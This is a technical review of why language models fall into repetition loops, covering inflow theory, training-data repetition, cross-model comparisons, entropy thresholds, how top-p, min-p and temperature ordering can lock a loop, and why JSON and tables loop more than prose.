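Other results also argue against a single loop circuit. When the researchers switched off the three neurons in E2B's layer 10 that most strongly promoted the loop, 4 of the original 13 loops remained, each repeating a constellation name, so other neurons could evidently sustain the loop. The ranking of neurons also changed between looping responses, even for the same prompt. In E4B, the top 100 neurons from two responses to the same prompt overlapped by only about 10% on average.

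The best layer to edit was sometimes different from the one where the looping token seemed to originate. In E2B, layers 13 to 15 had the strongest effect on that token's probability, but editing layers 10 and 12 worked better. The later layers may carry out a repetition that earlier layers have made likely. Measuring one token inside an established loop can't show whether an edit would have prevented the loop.

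### Does repetition come from the language itself?

The circuits explain how a trained model repeats itself, but not why training produces them. An early explanation, from *A Theoretical Analysis of the Repetition Problem in Text Generation* (Fu, Lam and colleagues, 2020), is that many different words in a language tend to lead to the same next word, so a text easily returns to a word it has already used.

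One analysis represents a language model as a Markov chain, in which the next word depends only on the current one. A word's inflow is the sum of its probabilities of following each word in the vocabulary. If "in" leads to "the" with probability 0.3, "on" with 0.4 and "under" with 0.5, these three words alone give "the" an inflow of 1.2. A word can have a high inflow without being frequent, because the many words that lead to it may be rare.

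To measure how easily such a model repeats itself, Fu and colleagues define an average repetition probability:

R = sum over k from 1 to infinity of tr(B^(2k)) / (ζn)^k

B is the matrix of probabilities of moving from one word to another, n is the size of the vocabulary, and ζ is the share of entries in B that are nonzero. On average, ζn different words can follow a given word. The trace tr(B^(2k)) adds up every word's probability of returning to itself after 2k steps, which is an upper limit on the probability of returning after k steps twice in a row. Dividing by (ζn)^k accounts for the number of k-step paths, because a true repetition must take the same path both times.

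Fu and colleagues then derive an upper bound on R that increases with a word's inflow, calculated over two steps. This does not prove that high inflow causes repetition, because R can stay the same when its upper bound rises.

The more serious problem is that earlier copies do not affect the probabilities in a Markov chain. If the probability of moving from "love" to "oranges" is 0.02, it is still 0.02 after a hundred copies of "I love oranges." Such a model can repeat words, but it cannot show self-reinforcement. Xu and colleagues raise a similar objection. Fu and colleagues extend their result to more general models, but they assume that the differences from the Markov chain are independent and average zero, whereas in a loop those differences all favour the repeated text.

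They also tried to reduce repetition by merging common word pairs into single tokens, so that "involved in" becomes one unit. In a translation test, this reduced repeated n-grams from 3.3% to 2.8% with almost no loss of quality. It also reduced repetition in open-ended text, but the example they print still contains four sentences about a battalion in Operation Iraqi Freedom that differ only in the month and the final word. The method seems to help more with short repeats than with repeated sentences.

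### Does repetition come from the training data?

Li, Lan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Repetition In Repetition Out* that models repeat themselves because they learn from repetitive text. They sorted the texts in each of five datasets by their share of repeated 2-grams, divided each dataset into six parts with equal numbers of words, and trained a separate GPT-2 model on each part. Within each dataset, models trained on more repetitive text produced more repetition. The models' output contained more than ten times as much repetition as the training text.

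This experiment keeps the model and the amount of data the same, but the parts may differ in more than repetition. For instance, the most repetitive articles might cover different subjects or contain more lists. A second experiment addresses this by training on the complete datasets while hiding some repeated words.

Repetition dropout finds n-grams that occur more than once in a training text and randomly prevents the attention heads from using many of them. The model still has to predict the repeated words, but it often can't use their other occurrences. As a control, the researchers hid the same number of randomly chosen words. The table shows the share of repeated 4-grams in 128-token continuations with greedy decoding.

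| Training method | Wikitext-103 | FreeLaw | OpenWebText2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 32.6% | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| Random words hidden | 22.7% | 27.8% | 52.3% |
| Repeated words hidden | 2.1% | 3.5% | 11.1% |
| Human text | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.6% |

Hiding repeated words reduced repetition far more than hiding random ones, which is strong causal evidence that GPT-2 models learn to loop by using repeated words in their training text. However, the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the data from that of the network as cleanly as the paper suggests. It kept the texts the same but changed what the attention heads could use, so it may have worked by preventing the model from developing its copying circuits.

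Learning to copy earlier words helps a model predict text. Li and colleagues examined 300 repeated 2-grams in Wikipedia text and judged that about half were grammatical, such as articles and conjunctions. About a quarter were linked to the subject of the text, and the rest were set expressions such as "pair of". When they hid the earlier occurrences from an ordinary GPT-2, the probability of the subject words fell noticeably, while that of the others hardly changed. An article about generals will probably mention generals again, so a model that can copy the word predicts the article better. Hiding repeated words through repetition dropout made predictions worse, raising perplexity on Wikitext-103 from 22.0 to 28.3, while hiding random words raised it only to 23.5.

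Yan and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by counting words in 5.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia. The more often a word had already occurred in a passage, the more likely it was to occur again. A model trained to predict such text should learn to raise a word's probability each time it appears. The counts can't show that models learn to repeat words this way, and part of the trend may exist because the words that reach high counts are common ones, which are likely to recur anyway.

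Li and colleagues argue that repetition in the data also explains the other theories. They tested the inflow theory by merging different sets of word pairs before training. Merging all the high-inflow pairs reduced repeated 4-grams from 32.6% to 28.4%. Merging only those repeated within a text reduced them to 27.1%, although it affected about a quarter as many words. Merging the same number of random high-inflow pairs increased repetition to 37.6%. Any benefit from Fu and colleagues' method therefore seems to come from merging the repeated pairs.

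The argument is less convincing for a training method called ScaleGrad, which discourages the model from reusing any earlier word. ScaleGrad reduced repeated 4-grams to 4.4%, compared with 6.9% when the researchers applied it only to words that were repeated in the training text and 10.9% when they applied it to an equal number of random earlier words. Targeting repeated words worked better than targeting random ones, but the random selection still removed about two-thirds of the repetition.

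The researchers also fine-tuned Llama2-7B, a larger and newer model, on different sets of instructions. Before fine-tuning, 48% of the 2-grams in its output were repeats. After training on Alpaca, a set of instructions with little repetition, the share fell to 15%. When they instead trained the model on a set they had made from Wikipedia text, with nearly twice as much repetition as Alpaca, the share rose to 54%. The two sets also differ in subject and style, so this test can't isolate the effect of repetition.

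### Models trained on the same data still differ

If training data alone determined how a model repeats itself, models of similar size trained on the same text should behave alike. Vera Zúñiga (2026) checked this in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* by comparing 17 existing models. Seven of them, from four families, were trained on the Pile, a large collection of English text, and fell into two groups, each made up of models of similar size.

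The test gives a model two random tokens and takes its most probable next token. It then drops the first token, feeds the remaining two back in, and repeats the process. Some models eventually produce the same token forever. The score is the share of 96 random starting pairs that end this way. These are the results for the smaller group.

| Model | Starts that end in one repeated token |
|---|---|
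| Pythia-160M | 43% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 5% |
| RWKV-4-169M | 0% |
| Mamba-130M | 0% |

The difference between families persisted across model sizes. All four Pythia models, from 70 million to 1 billion parameters, scored at least 36%, while the three GPT-Neo models, from 125 million to 2.7 billion, scored no more than about 5%. Both families are transformers, so that broad architecture can't explain the gap. They differ in their tokenizers, training schedules and the order of their training data, and Vera Zúñiga doesn't claim to know which difference matters.

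Six of these seven Pythia and GPT-Neo models most often ended up at the newline token. The Pythia models then usually kept producing newlines, whereas the GPT-Neo models moved on to something else. Vera Zúñiga suggests that the training data determines which token a model tends to reach, while some property of the network determines whether the model keeps repeating it.

The census is further evidence against the inflow theory. In 12 of the 13 models where the comparison was possible, the most common final token was in the top 10% by inflow, but these were also very common tokens. Only one model had a final token with higher inflow than was typical of 50 tokens of similar frequency.

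This test counts only loops of a single token, so a model that scores 0% could still repeat a phrase indefinitely. It also gives the model only two tokens of context at a time, which is too little for a sentence to reinforce itself. Vera Zúñiga reports that when the context grew to 16 tokens, the score fell to zero in four of six models, and that a nine-token prefix can change a model's result considerably.

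The census is also observational, so it can't refute the training experiments of Li and colleagues, as Vera Zúñiga acknowledges. One comparison came closer to testing the effect of the training data. A version of Pythia trained on the Pile with near-duplicate documents removed scored 43%, against 46% for the ordinary version of the same size. But because the deduplicated dataset was smaller, this model was trained on much of its text twice, which put some of the repetition back.

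The two explanations are compatible. Copying helps a model predict ordinary text, and the network's design and training could still affect how strongly it copies and whether it stops. To find out how much each contributes, researchers could train several kinds of network on the same text, with and without access to the repeated words, and compare how often they loop when generating long passages.

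## Why do repeated sentences vanish past a threshold while repeated words persist?

Basu and colleagues found that repetition of short n-grams fell almost linearly as the cross-entropy rate rose, while repetition of long n-grams dropped to nearly zero and stayed there. The paper describes long n-gram repetition as very close to zero above 3 bits per token, but puts the threshold for repeated sentences at around 2.5 bits for GPT-2. Both numbers are readings from one plot, so the threshold is best treated as a range.

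The GPT-2 texts in the paper's appendix show the same pattern. The last column gives the share of six-word sequences that had already appeared in the same text, ignoring case and punctuation.

| Bits per token | Source of the text | Repeated words | Repeated six-word runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | Mirostat, target 1 | 81% | 40% |
| 1.47 | Top-p, p = 0.4 | 74% | 36% |
| 1.83 | Mirostat, target 1.8 | 60% | 10% |
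| 1.89 | Top-p, p = 0.4 | 63% | 19% |
| 1.99 | Mirostat, target 2 | 72% | 11% |
| 3.00 | Mirostat, target 3 | 41% | 2% |
| 3.94 | Mirostat, target 4 | 40% | 0% |
| 4.93 | Mirostat, target 5 | 29% | 0% |
| 5.29 | Human | 37% | 0% |
| 5.74 | Mirostat, target 6 | 33% | 0% |
| 6.34 | Pure sampling | 20% | 0% |

Between 1.47 and 3 bits, the share of repeated words falls by a little under half, while the share of repeated six-word runs falls from 36% to 2%. The repeated runs that remain at 3 bits come from two phrases built around names, the Royal Naval Institute and HMS Queen Elizabeth. Human raters saw two longer texts at 2.5 bits, each of which repeats a single run of eight or nine words.

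The looping rates in Holtzman and colleagues' much larger comparison point to a similar range, falling below 1% somewhere between 1.80 and 2.78 bits.

Basu and colleagues left the theory of repetition to future work. The explanation below combines results from other studies, and nobody appears to have tested it as a whole.

### Every token has to match

A sentence repeats only if the sampler picks the matching token at every position. The probability of a copy is therefore the product of its tokens' probabilities, which makes long spans much less likely to repeat than short ones.

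| Probability of each matching token | 1 token | 6 tokens | 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.016 | 0.000001 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.12 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.36 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.82 |

A sentence repeats exactly only if every one of its tokens repeats. If each token has a 0.5 probability of repeating, a one-token word repeats half the time, but a 20-token sentence repeats about once in a million attempts. At a probability of 0.99, the sentence repeats 82% of the time.

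Chen and Wang prove that, for any sampler, this product gives the exact probability that a loop continues for any given number of further copies. As long as the loop continues, the context at each step is known in advance, so running the model once over the repeated text gives all the probabilities. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, checked such calculations against sampling from GPT-2 and Pythia-160M. All 24 comparisons for each model agreed to within two standard errors.

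Multiplying token probabilities explains why long repeats disappear before short ones, but not why GPT-2 repeats whole sentences. At an average of 1.47 bits per token, a typical run of six tokens has a probability of about 1 in 450, yet more than a third of the six-word runs in the text at that level are repeats. The tokens in the repeated runs must have been far more probable than average.

### Each copy improves the odds of the next

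Those higher probabilities come from self-reinforcement. The first copy of a sentence is unlikely, but each copy makes the next more likely, which moves the text from the top row of the table towards the bottom row.

Farid measured this change in GPT-2, which continued 40 prompts with greedy decoding and ended in a loop on 37 of them. For each pass through a loop, he recorded its weakest point, the smallest gap between the logits of the repeating token and the next most likely token. The median gap was 0.36 in the second pass, 2.33 in the sixth and 3.63 in the twentieth. At those gaps, the repeating token is 1.4, 10 and 38 times as likely as the next token, so its probability is at most 0.59, 0.91 and 0.97.

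Near the bottom of the table, small differences in these probabilities have large effects. If each copy of a sentence has the same probability Q of leading to another, the expected number of further copies is Q/(1 − Q). For a 20-token sentence, that is 4.5 copies at a probability of 0.99 per token but only 0.6 at 0.95. These per-token probabilities differ by just 0.06 bits. Feedback widens the gap, because a loop that lasts beyond its first few passes becomes harder to leave, while one that breaks early produces only a repeated sentence or two.

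A modest change in the sampling setting should therefore separate text that usually loops from text that rarely does. Farid generated three 200-token texts from each of the 40 prompts at several temperatures. In GPT-2, 68% of texts ended in a loop at a temperature of 0.3, 27% at 0.5, at most 6% at 0.7 and none from 0.9 upwards. Pythia-160M looped more often at low temperatures, in 74% of texts at 0.3 and 48% at 0.5, but also stopped looping by 0.9. The decline is steep but not abrupt. Each loop has its own weakest token, so even if each one stopped abruptly, the average over many prompts would fall more smoothly.

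In the same texts, shorter repeats seem to persist at higher temperatures than loops do. Fewer than half of GPT-2's texts ended in an exact loop above a temperature of about 0.43. The share that either ended in a loop or had more repeated 4-grams than 95% of human passages didn't fall below half until about 0.67.

If the abrupt change depends on copying that the model learns during training, a barely trained model shouldn't show it. Nakaishi and colleagues examined Pythia-160M at several stages of training. The correlations in its text hardly varied with temperature after 0 and 16 training steps, but from about step 128 they depended on temperature much as they do in the finished model. This fits the explanation, but the researchers measured patterns in parts of speech, which can't show that exact copying caused the change.

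### Words repeat without any copying

Single words recur even without a loop or feedback. Under Zipf's law with an exponent of 1 and a vocabulary of 50,000, the most common token makes up about 9% of a text, or about 17 occurrences in 200 tokens. All but the first count as repeats, so this token alone adds about 8 percentage points to the repetition score.

Drawing 200 tokens independently from the whole distribution, with no grammar, topic or memory, would make about 27% of them repeats on average. A repeated six-token run would appear in only about one such text in 100,000. The three least predictable model texts in the first table have between 20% and 33% repeated words and no repeated six-word runs, which is close to what random drawing would produce.

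Writers have other reasons to reuse words. Basu and colleagues point out that people have to repeat common pronouns and conjunctions, so a good sampler shouldn't eliminate word repetition. Xu and colleagues note that names, set phrases and proverbs also recur throughout long documents such as Wikipedia articles, and they want a model to keep copying these from its context. Their training method therefore penalises artificially repeated sentences but still trains the model on ordinary text, where such repetition is useful.

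Unlike words, whole sentences rarely need repeating, because there is almost always another way to write the next one and usually something new to say. In good prose, word repetition therefore levels off well above zero, while sentence repetition can fall almost to zero.

The six-word runs about HMS Queen Elizabeth fall between these cases. A long name or a fixed expression can recur for the same reasons as a single word, so even a good text may repeat a few six-word runs.

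### An average can hide a loop

A text can contain a loop even if its average surprisal is high. Suppose each token in a loop has a surprisal of 0.1 bits and every other token has 5 bits. Loop tokens could then make up 41% of a text that averages 3 bits, because 0.41 × 0.1 + 0.59 × 5 is about 3. In a 200-token text, that is enough for four extra copies of a 20-token sentence. If the copies followed one another directly, about 38% of the text's 6-grams would be repeats, even though its average surprisal is above the threshold.

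Quality can vary widely within a single text. Mikhaylovskiy reports that long texts generated at moderate temperatures sometimes went from gibberish back to human-like prose and then decayed again.

Such a mixture should still be uncommon with an ordinary sampler. GPT-2 averages 5 bits per token outside the loop only if it samples from nearly its full distribution. At a surprisal of 0.1 bits, each token in the loop has a probability of 0.93, so without truncation GPT-2 would repeat a 20-token sentence in full only one time in four. The loop would usually end before it filled much of the text. But at 0.01 bits per token, GPT-2 would repeat the sentence 87% of the time, and even pure sampling could take a while to leave the loop.

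The threshold therefore depends on how the sampler reaches its average. Mirostat adjusts its cutoff after every token. With a target of 3 bits and a learning rate of 0.1, each loop token at 0.1 bits raises the cutoff by 0.29 bits. A single 20-token copy raises it by 5.8 bits, which lets in many tokens that could break the loop.

The Mirostat variant that uses the average surprisal of all the text so far responds much more slowly. If the first 100 tokens average 5 bits, above the target of 3, and a loop at 0.1 bits then begins, the overall average stays above the target for the first 68 tokens of the loop. The sampler would keep lowering the cutoff through more than three copies of a 20-token sentence, removing tokens that could end the loop.

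This example is invented, but it would explain why the variant repeated more 6-grams than ordinary Mirostat in Basu and colleagues' tests. To prevent loops, surprisal has to stay high throughout the text.

### Other models, lengths and tasks

No study appears to have repeated the n-gram curves on a current model, so the evidence on how well the threshold applies to current models is indirect. Basu and colleagues plotted the curves for one other model, CTRL, and found the same general pattern. However, CTRL's 6-gram repetition fell much faster than GPT-2's and began falling at a different cross-entropy rate.

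Instruction-tuned models probably differ even more. In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) measured the branching factor, the effective number of plausible next tokens, calculated as 2 to the power of the average entropy in bits. They compared base and instruction-tuned models from the Llama families at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9. Tuning reduced the branching factor by a factor of 2 to 5 overall, lowering entropy by 1 to 2.3 bits per token. At the start of a response, the branching factor could fall from 12 to 1.2, and entropy from about 3.6 bits to 0.3.

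Yang and colleagues calculated entropy after truncation, so those values are somewhat lower than cross-entropy rates would be, but the comparison is still informative. An entropy of 0.3 bits in the first few tokens of a response can't be the result of a loop, because the response contains almost nothing of its own to repeat yet. A rule that treated everything below 2.5 bits as repetitive would flag a lot of good output from an instruction-tuned model. If such a model has a similar threshold, it is probably much lower than GPT-2's.

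Text length affects the threshold in two opposing ways, because a longer text gives loops more chances to start but also gives each loop more chances to end. Farid calculated that a typical GPT-2 loop has even odds of surviving one further pass at a temperature of 0.67, and 1,024 passes at 0.40. A sampler that seems stuck in a 200-token test might therefore escape in a longer one. The number of distinct repeating patterns also grew in proportion to length in Nakaishi and colleagues' low-temperature texts.

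It also matters whether the model can stop when it has finished. In *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) asked nine models for pieces of at least 2,000 words and let them end naturally. With truncation at a temperature of 1, between 90% and 93% of the texts didn't end in a loop and were reasonably coherent in every sampled passage, according to a judging model. In another test, the researchers prevented ten models from stopping before 16,000 tokens, and the judge's scores for fiction fell from about 5 out of 10 at the start to about 2.5 at the end under every truncation rule. The scores cover other faults as well as loops, and the two tests used different prompts, so they don't give a threshold for long texts. But they suggest that a result from a model that can stop may not apply to one that has to keep writing.

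The task has a clearer effect. With the developers' recommended settings, Chen and Wang found loops in 0% of Qwen3-4B's responses to prose prompts and 7% of Llama-3.1-8B's. For structured output such as JSON, tables and logs, the rates were 21% and 16%. When they removed truncation and set the temperature to 1, 24 of Qwen3-4B's 360 structured responses still looped until they reached the 3,000-token limit, while none of Llama's did. These settings, known as pure sampling, give about the highest surprisal a model can reach without a temperature above 1, so no ordinary setting would have put Qwen3-4B safely past a threshold on these prompts.

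Structured output also makes 6-gram repetition a less reliable sign of looping. A correct list of JSON records repeats the same field names and punctuation in every record, so its 6-gram repetition can stay far above zero without any loop. A threshold based on near-zero 6-gram repetition makes sense for prose, but applying it to such a list would mean treating the required format as a fault.

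## Which sampling settings let a running loop end?

A running loop ends only if the sampler picks a token other than the next one in the loop. Chen and Wang work out when the common decoding rules allow this. They call a state a lock when the sampler discards every token except the next one in the loop, so the model has to continue the loop.

### The chance of another copy

As with any repeated sentence, the probability of one more copy is the product of its tokens' probabilities under the sampler. If Q(j) is this product when the context already holds j copies, then the probability that a loop with k copies lasts for at least m more is

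Q(k) × Q(k + 1) × ... × Q(k + m − 1)

Suppose the context contains "the cat sat ." three times, and the model gives the loop's next tokens these invented probabilities, which rise with each copy.

| Copy | the | cat | sat | . | Whole copy, pure sampling | Whole copy, top-p 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| Fifth | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 1 |
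| Sixth | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.995 | 0.92 | 1 |

Under pure sampling, the loop continues through all three copies with probability 0.73 × 0.86 × 0.92, or about 57%. Top-p sampling at 0.9 raises this to 93%. The first "the" has a probability of only 0.85, which is below 0.9, so the sampler must keep a second token. If that token is "a", with a probability of 0.06, rescaling raises the probability of "the" to 0.85/0.91, or 0.93. At every later position, the loop token has a probability of at least 0.9, so the sampler keeps only that token. After the first "the", the loop therefore can't end unless the probability of a loop token falls below 0.9.

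The formula also covers samplers that change their settings during generation, such as Mirostat, because those settings depend only on the text so far. In a check with the transformers library, loops continued in 78.9% of sampled runs, compared with a calculated 78.6%.

### When each sampler locks

| Sampler | A step in the loop locks when |
|---|---|
| Pure sampling, at any temperature above zero | never |
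| Top-k alone, with k of 2 or more | never |
| Top-p, with p above 1/2 | the loop token's probability is at least p |
| Min-p, with fraction f | the loop token is more than 1/f times as likely as its best rival |
| Greedy decoding | the loop token is the most probable token |

When p is above 1/2, top-p sampling keeps only the loop token if that token's probability is at least p, because it is then the most probable token and reaches the required total alone. If its probability is below p, at least one other token can be sampled.

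The rule can fail when p is 1/2 or less. If p is 0.4, for example, a loop token with a probability of 0.42 could rank behind a rival with 0.5. Top-p would then keep only the rival, forcing the model out of the loop.

Min-p removes every token whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely token's, however much probability the removed tokens have in total. With a fraction of 0.1 and a loop token at 0.50, the cutoff is 0.05. If no other token has more than 0.04, only the loop token can be sampled, although half the probability lies outside the loop. Top-p at 0.9 would keep many alternatives in this case. But if the loop token is at 0.90 and a single alternative is at 0.095, top-p keeps only the loop token, while min-p also keeps the alternative because it is above the cutoff of 0.09.

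Combining sampling rules can make it easier for a loop to lock. By default, llama.cpp applies top-k before top-p and rescales the probabilities in between. If the loop token has a probability of 0.88 and top-k keeps 20 tokens with a total probability of 0.97, rescaling raises the loop token to 0.907. Top-p at 0.9 then keeps only that token, so the loop cannot end at that step.

Under pure sampling, there is always some chance of leaving a loop because the softmax gives every token a nonzero probability. But the loop is certain to end only if the chances of leaving during each copy add up to infinity, which depends on how fast self-reinforcement shrinks them. If the chance of leaving during copy j is 1/j, starting from the second copy, the probability of still being in the loop after N copies is 1/N, which goes to zero. If the chance is 1/j², that probability stays above one half however many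 copies follow.

Chen and Wang checked the conditions for top-p and min-p on four models, at about 160,000 positions each. The conditions correctly predicted at every position whether the step was locked.

### How truncation removes the exit

Truncation is useful in ordinary text because it keeps out implausible tokens. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) considers a model that gives such tokens a combined probability of 3% at each step. With pure sampling, the chance that 500 tokens include none of them is about 1 in 4 million.

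If the token that continues a loop has a probability of 0.97, top-p sampling at 0.9 or 0.95 discards the other 3%, which includes every token that could end the loop. Top-p uses only the probabilities, which can be the same in a loop as halfway through a familiar name, where near-certainty is justified.

Even a small chance of leaving at each step adds up over a long loop. *FOCUS & RePAIR* bounds the probability of sustained looping by *p* × *s*ⁿ, where *p* is the chance of entering a loop, *s* is the chance of staying in it at each step, and *n* is the number of steps. Halving *p* halves this limit. Lowering *s* from 0.99 to 0.98 reduces the chance that a loop continues for 100 more steps from 37% to 13%. In a lock, *s* is 1, so the loop continues indefinitely.

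A loop also ends if the model picks the token that ends the text. In *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding*, Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2020) proved that greedy decoding, beam search, top-k and top-p can all run forever on a model that would always stop under pure sampling. Their proof uses a model built to rank the end token last at every step, so it shows only that this can happen. Their experiments suggest that something similar happens in practice. When they fine-tuned the small GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and used greedy decoding, 38% of its continuations hadn't ended after 500 tokens. They proposed always keeping the end token as a candidate, which makes the text end eventually, though it can still be repetitive until then.

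### Temperature before or after truncation

If the program applies temperature before top-p, lowering the temperature makes it easier for a loop to lock, meaning that top-p removes every token except the one that continues the loop. Suppose that the loop token has a single rival, which holds all the remaining probability. With top-p set to 0.9, the loop locks when the odds in favour of the loop token are at least 9 to 1. A temperature of 0.7 raises the original odds to the power 1/0.7, so they need to be only 9^0.7, or about 4.66 to 1, which is a probability of about 0.823.

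A loop token with a probability of 0.823 or above therefore always locks with these settings. It can lock at a lower probability if the remainder is split among several other tokens, because a low temperature shrinks small probabilities the most. For example, if the loop token is at 0.75 and five others are at 0.05 each, a temperature of 0.7 raises the loop token to 0.905, which locks it. Temperature affects min-p in the same way. With a min-p fraction of 0.1, the loop token normally has to be more than 10 times as likely as the next most likely token to lock, but at a temperature of 0.7 about 5 times is enough.

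If truncation comes first, as in llama.cpp, the threshold stays at 0.9. Temperature then only redistributes probability among the tokens that remain, and if one token remains, it has a probability of 1 at any temperature. According to Roush and colleagues, vLLM and SGLang, two programs for serving models to many users, apply temperature first, as transformers does. The same temperature and truncation settings can therefore let a loop end in one program but not in another.

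Top-p locks a loop when it removes every token except the one that continues the loop. A temperature above 1 makes this less likely if it is applied before truncation. With a temperature of 1.5, top-p at 0.9 can lock a loop only if the loop token's original probability is at least 0.964. No temperature applied after truncation can undo a lock, because only one token is left to sample.

### How often test loops lock

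Chen and Wang measured locking in the same eleven models, and with the same kind of repeated text, as in their self-reinforcement test. They used 150 spans per model, including sentences, lines of dialogue, list items and code. They counted a span as locked if all its tokens stayed locked throughout the last ten repetitions.

| Model | Pure sampling | Top-p 0.9 | Min-p 0.1 | Temperature 0.7, then top-p 0.9 |
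|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0% | 71% | 85% | 89% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0% | 88% | 91% | 95% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0% | 95% | 97% | 100% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0% | 95% | 96% | 96% |
| The other seven models | 0% | 99–100% | 99–100% | 99–100% |

Applying a temperature of 0.7 first also made the final lock happen earlier in all eleven models. Depending on the model, the median span locked after 5 to 110 repetitions without it and after 3 to 38 with it.

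These percentages describe loops that somebody had already written out up to 200 times. A loop that arises during generation has to keep repeating until even its least likely token passes the threshold and the loop locks. Half of the test sentences first locked at every position only after 5 to 71 repetitions. When the text began with three copies, the average probability of staying in the loop to the end of the measurement under top-p at 0.9 was 70% for Qwen3-8B, 11% for Llama-3.1-8B and about 0.1% for Gemma-2-9B. So nearly every span can lock in Gemma, but very few would repeat long enough to do so. Loops that a model starts on its own are probably harder to leave, since their wording is already likely under the model.

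### Long loops without a lock

If locks were the main reason loops continue, removing truncation should end most loops. Chen and Wang tested this with 360 structured responses per setting from each of two models. The table shows how many responses looped until the 3,000-token limit.

| Setting | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' settings (temperature 0.6, with truncation) | 59 | 54 |
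| Temperature 0.6, no truncation | 53 | 40 |
| Temperature 1, no truncation | 24 | 0 |

No loop can lock under the settings in the last two rows. But at a temperature of 0.6, removing truncation prevented only 6 of Qwen's 59 loops and 14 of Llama's 54, and differences of that size could be due to chance. Raising the temperature to 1 had a much larger effect.

A low temperature can make a token that would end the loop so unlikely that it hardly matters whether truncation removes it. If each token in a loop has a probability of 0.99 at temperature 1 and a single alternative has the rest, the chance that the loop lasts 3,000 tokens is 0.99^3000, less than one in a trillion. At temperature 0.6, the odds of continuing at each step rise from 99 to 1 to about 2,100 to 1, and the chance of lasting 3,000 tokens rises to 24%.

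Some loops are very hard to leave even at temperature 1. After 200 repetitions, the median chance of leaving the loop during the next copy under pure sampling ranged from about 10% in Llama-3.2-3B to about 0.016% in Qwen3-8B. At 0.016%, a loop has a 98% chance of lasting another 150 copies. This probably explains why Qwen3-4B, a smaller model in the same family, still had 24 loops at the limit.

None of these structured-output runs combined temperature 1 with truncation, so they don't show how much truncation matters at that temperature. Roush and colleagues' test, which prevented models from stopping before 16,000 tokens, suggests that it matters a lot. At temperature 1, 95% to 100% of the texts ended in a loop with top-p, min-p and three newer rules, all of which can leave a single candidate. That is about as many as with greedy decoding. The rate was 56% with top-k at k = 50 and 41% with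 pure sampling, which always leave more than one candidate.

Together, the two experiments suggest that truncation makes the most difference when the temperature is high enough to give a token that would end the loop a realistic chance of being sampled. They used different models and tasks, though, and nobody seems to have varied temperature and truncation separately on the same prompts while counting loops at the limit.

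Getting out of a loop also doesn't guarantee good writing, since quality scores at temperature 1 differed little between samplers in the 16,000-token test.

### Why JSON, tables and lists loop more than prose

Chen and Wang ran five models with the developers' settings or similar ones on 24 prompts for structured output, including JSON, tables, logs, lists and dialogue. They also gave two of the models 12 prompts for prose.

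| Model | Structured responses with a loop | Structured responses that looped to the limit | Prose responses with a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 1% | 0.3% | not tested |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16% | 15% | 7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 21% | 16% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 25% | 24% | not tested |
| Phi-4-mini | 34% | 33% | not tested |

Once a structured response contained a loop, it rarely recovered. Across the five models, 319 of the 348 looping responses continued to the limit.

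One likely reason is that structured formats are repetitive even when the output is correct. After a few correct JSON records, the field names and punctuation are almost certain, and only the values vary. In prose, each new sentence can usually change direction at many points.

*Rethinking Repetition Problems of LLMs in Code Generation* (2025) shows this effect in a program written by CodeLlama, a model for code. The model wrote a long series of pointless conditions, each starting a new branch with the Python keyword "elif" (else if). The conditions differed, but the probability of "elif" rose with each branch, as did the average probability of all the tokens in a branch. This is a single example under greedy decoding, but it fits the earlier finding that tokens reinforce each other even when the tokens between them change.

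But format alone can't explain the looping rates. In another experiment, Chen and Wang wrote 24 tasks whose answers followed entirely from rules in the prompt, such as looking up values or sorting records. Each answer needed 24 to 64 records in JSON, CSV or a Markdown table. With the developers' settings, Qwen3-4B looped in 1 of 360 responses and Llama-3.1-8B in none. All of Llama's responses reached an answer, but about a quarter of Qwen's didn't.

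The difference may be that these tasks always specified the next record, while many of the other structured prompts asked for a set number of items that the model had to come up with itself. When the model runs out of new items, the format still requires another entry, and an earlier one fits. Gemma's list of constellations, which ended in 41 entries for "Volans", looks like an example. Chen and Wang don't test this explanation, and the two sets of tasks differ in other ways.

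*templar* (2026), which uses language models to build templates for radiology reports, gives an extreme example. One output from MedGemma-27B-IT listed 1,719 possible values for a field, only six of them distinct. The paper suggests that such repetition lengthens the output until it reaches the limit, which cuts off the JSON partway through and makes it invalid. A program that expects valid input may then be unable to use any of the file, whereas prose that falls into a loop still has a readable beginning.

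### Choosing settings

Greedy decoding is the riskiest choice for long outputs, because a loop continues as long as its next token is even slightly more probable than every alternative. Qwen's documentation tells users not to use it when Qwen3 is in thinking mode, since it can cause "endless repetitions". It recommends a temperature of 0.6, top-p of 0.95 and top-k of 20 instead. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends a temperature of 1 and warns that lower values may cause looping, particularly on difficult math or reasoning tasks.

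With the recommended Qwen settings, a fifth of Qwen3-4B's structured responses still looped, so settings that work for reasoning or prose may be a poor choice for a long table. Raising the temperature towards 1 is the first thing to try. If a lower temperature is necessary, applying it after truncation at least avoids lowering the threshold for a lock, though the results at 0.6 suggest the benefit may be small.

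Removing truncation as well can damage the content. At temperature 1 without truncation, Llama-3.1-8B had no loops at the limit, but its share of responses with at least 90% of the requested distinct items fell from 53% to 23%. Qwen3-4B's share rose from 15% to 21%. The best setting therefore depends on the model, and a test should count correct items as well as loops.

Raising the temperature far above 1 isn't a good way to end a loop either. When Roush and colleagues raised it from 1 to 2 before truncation, the median number of tokens kept by top-p at 0.9 rose from 2 to about 90,000. The loops disappeared because the text turned into nonsense.

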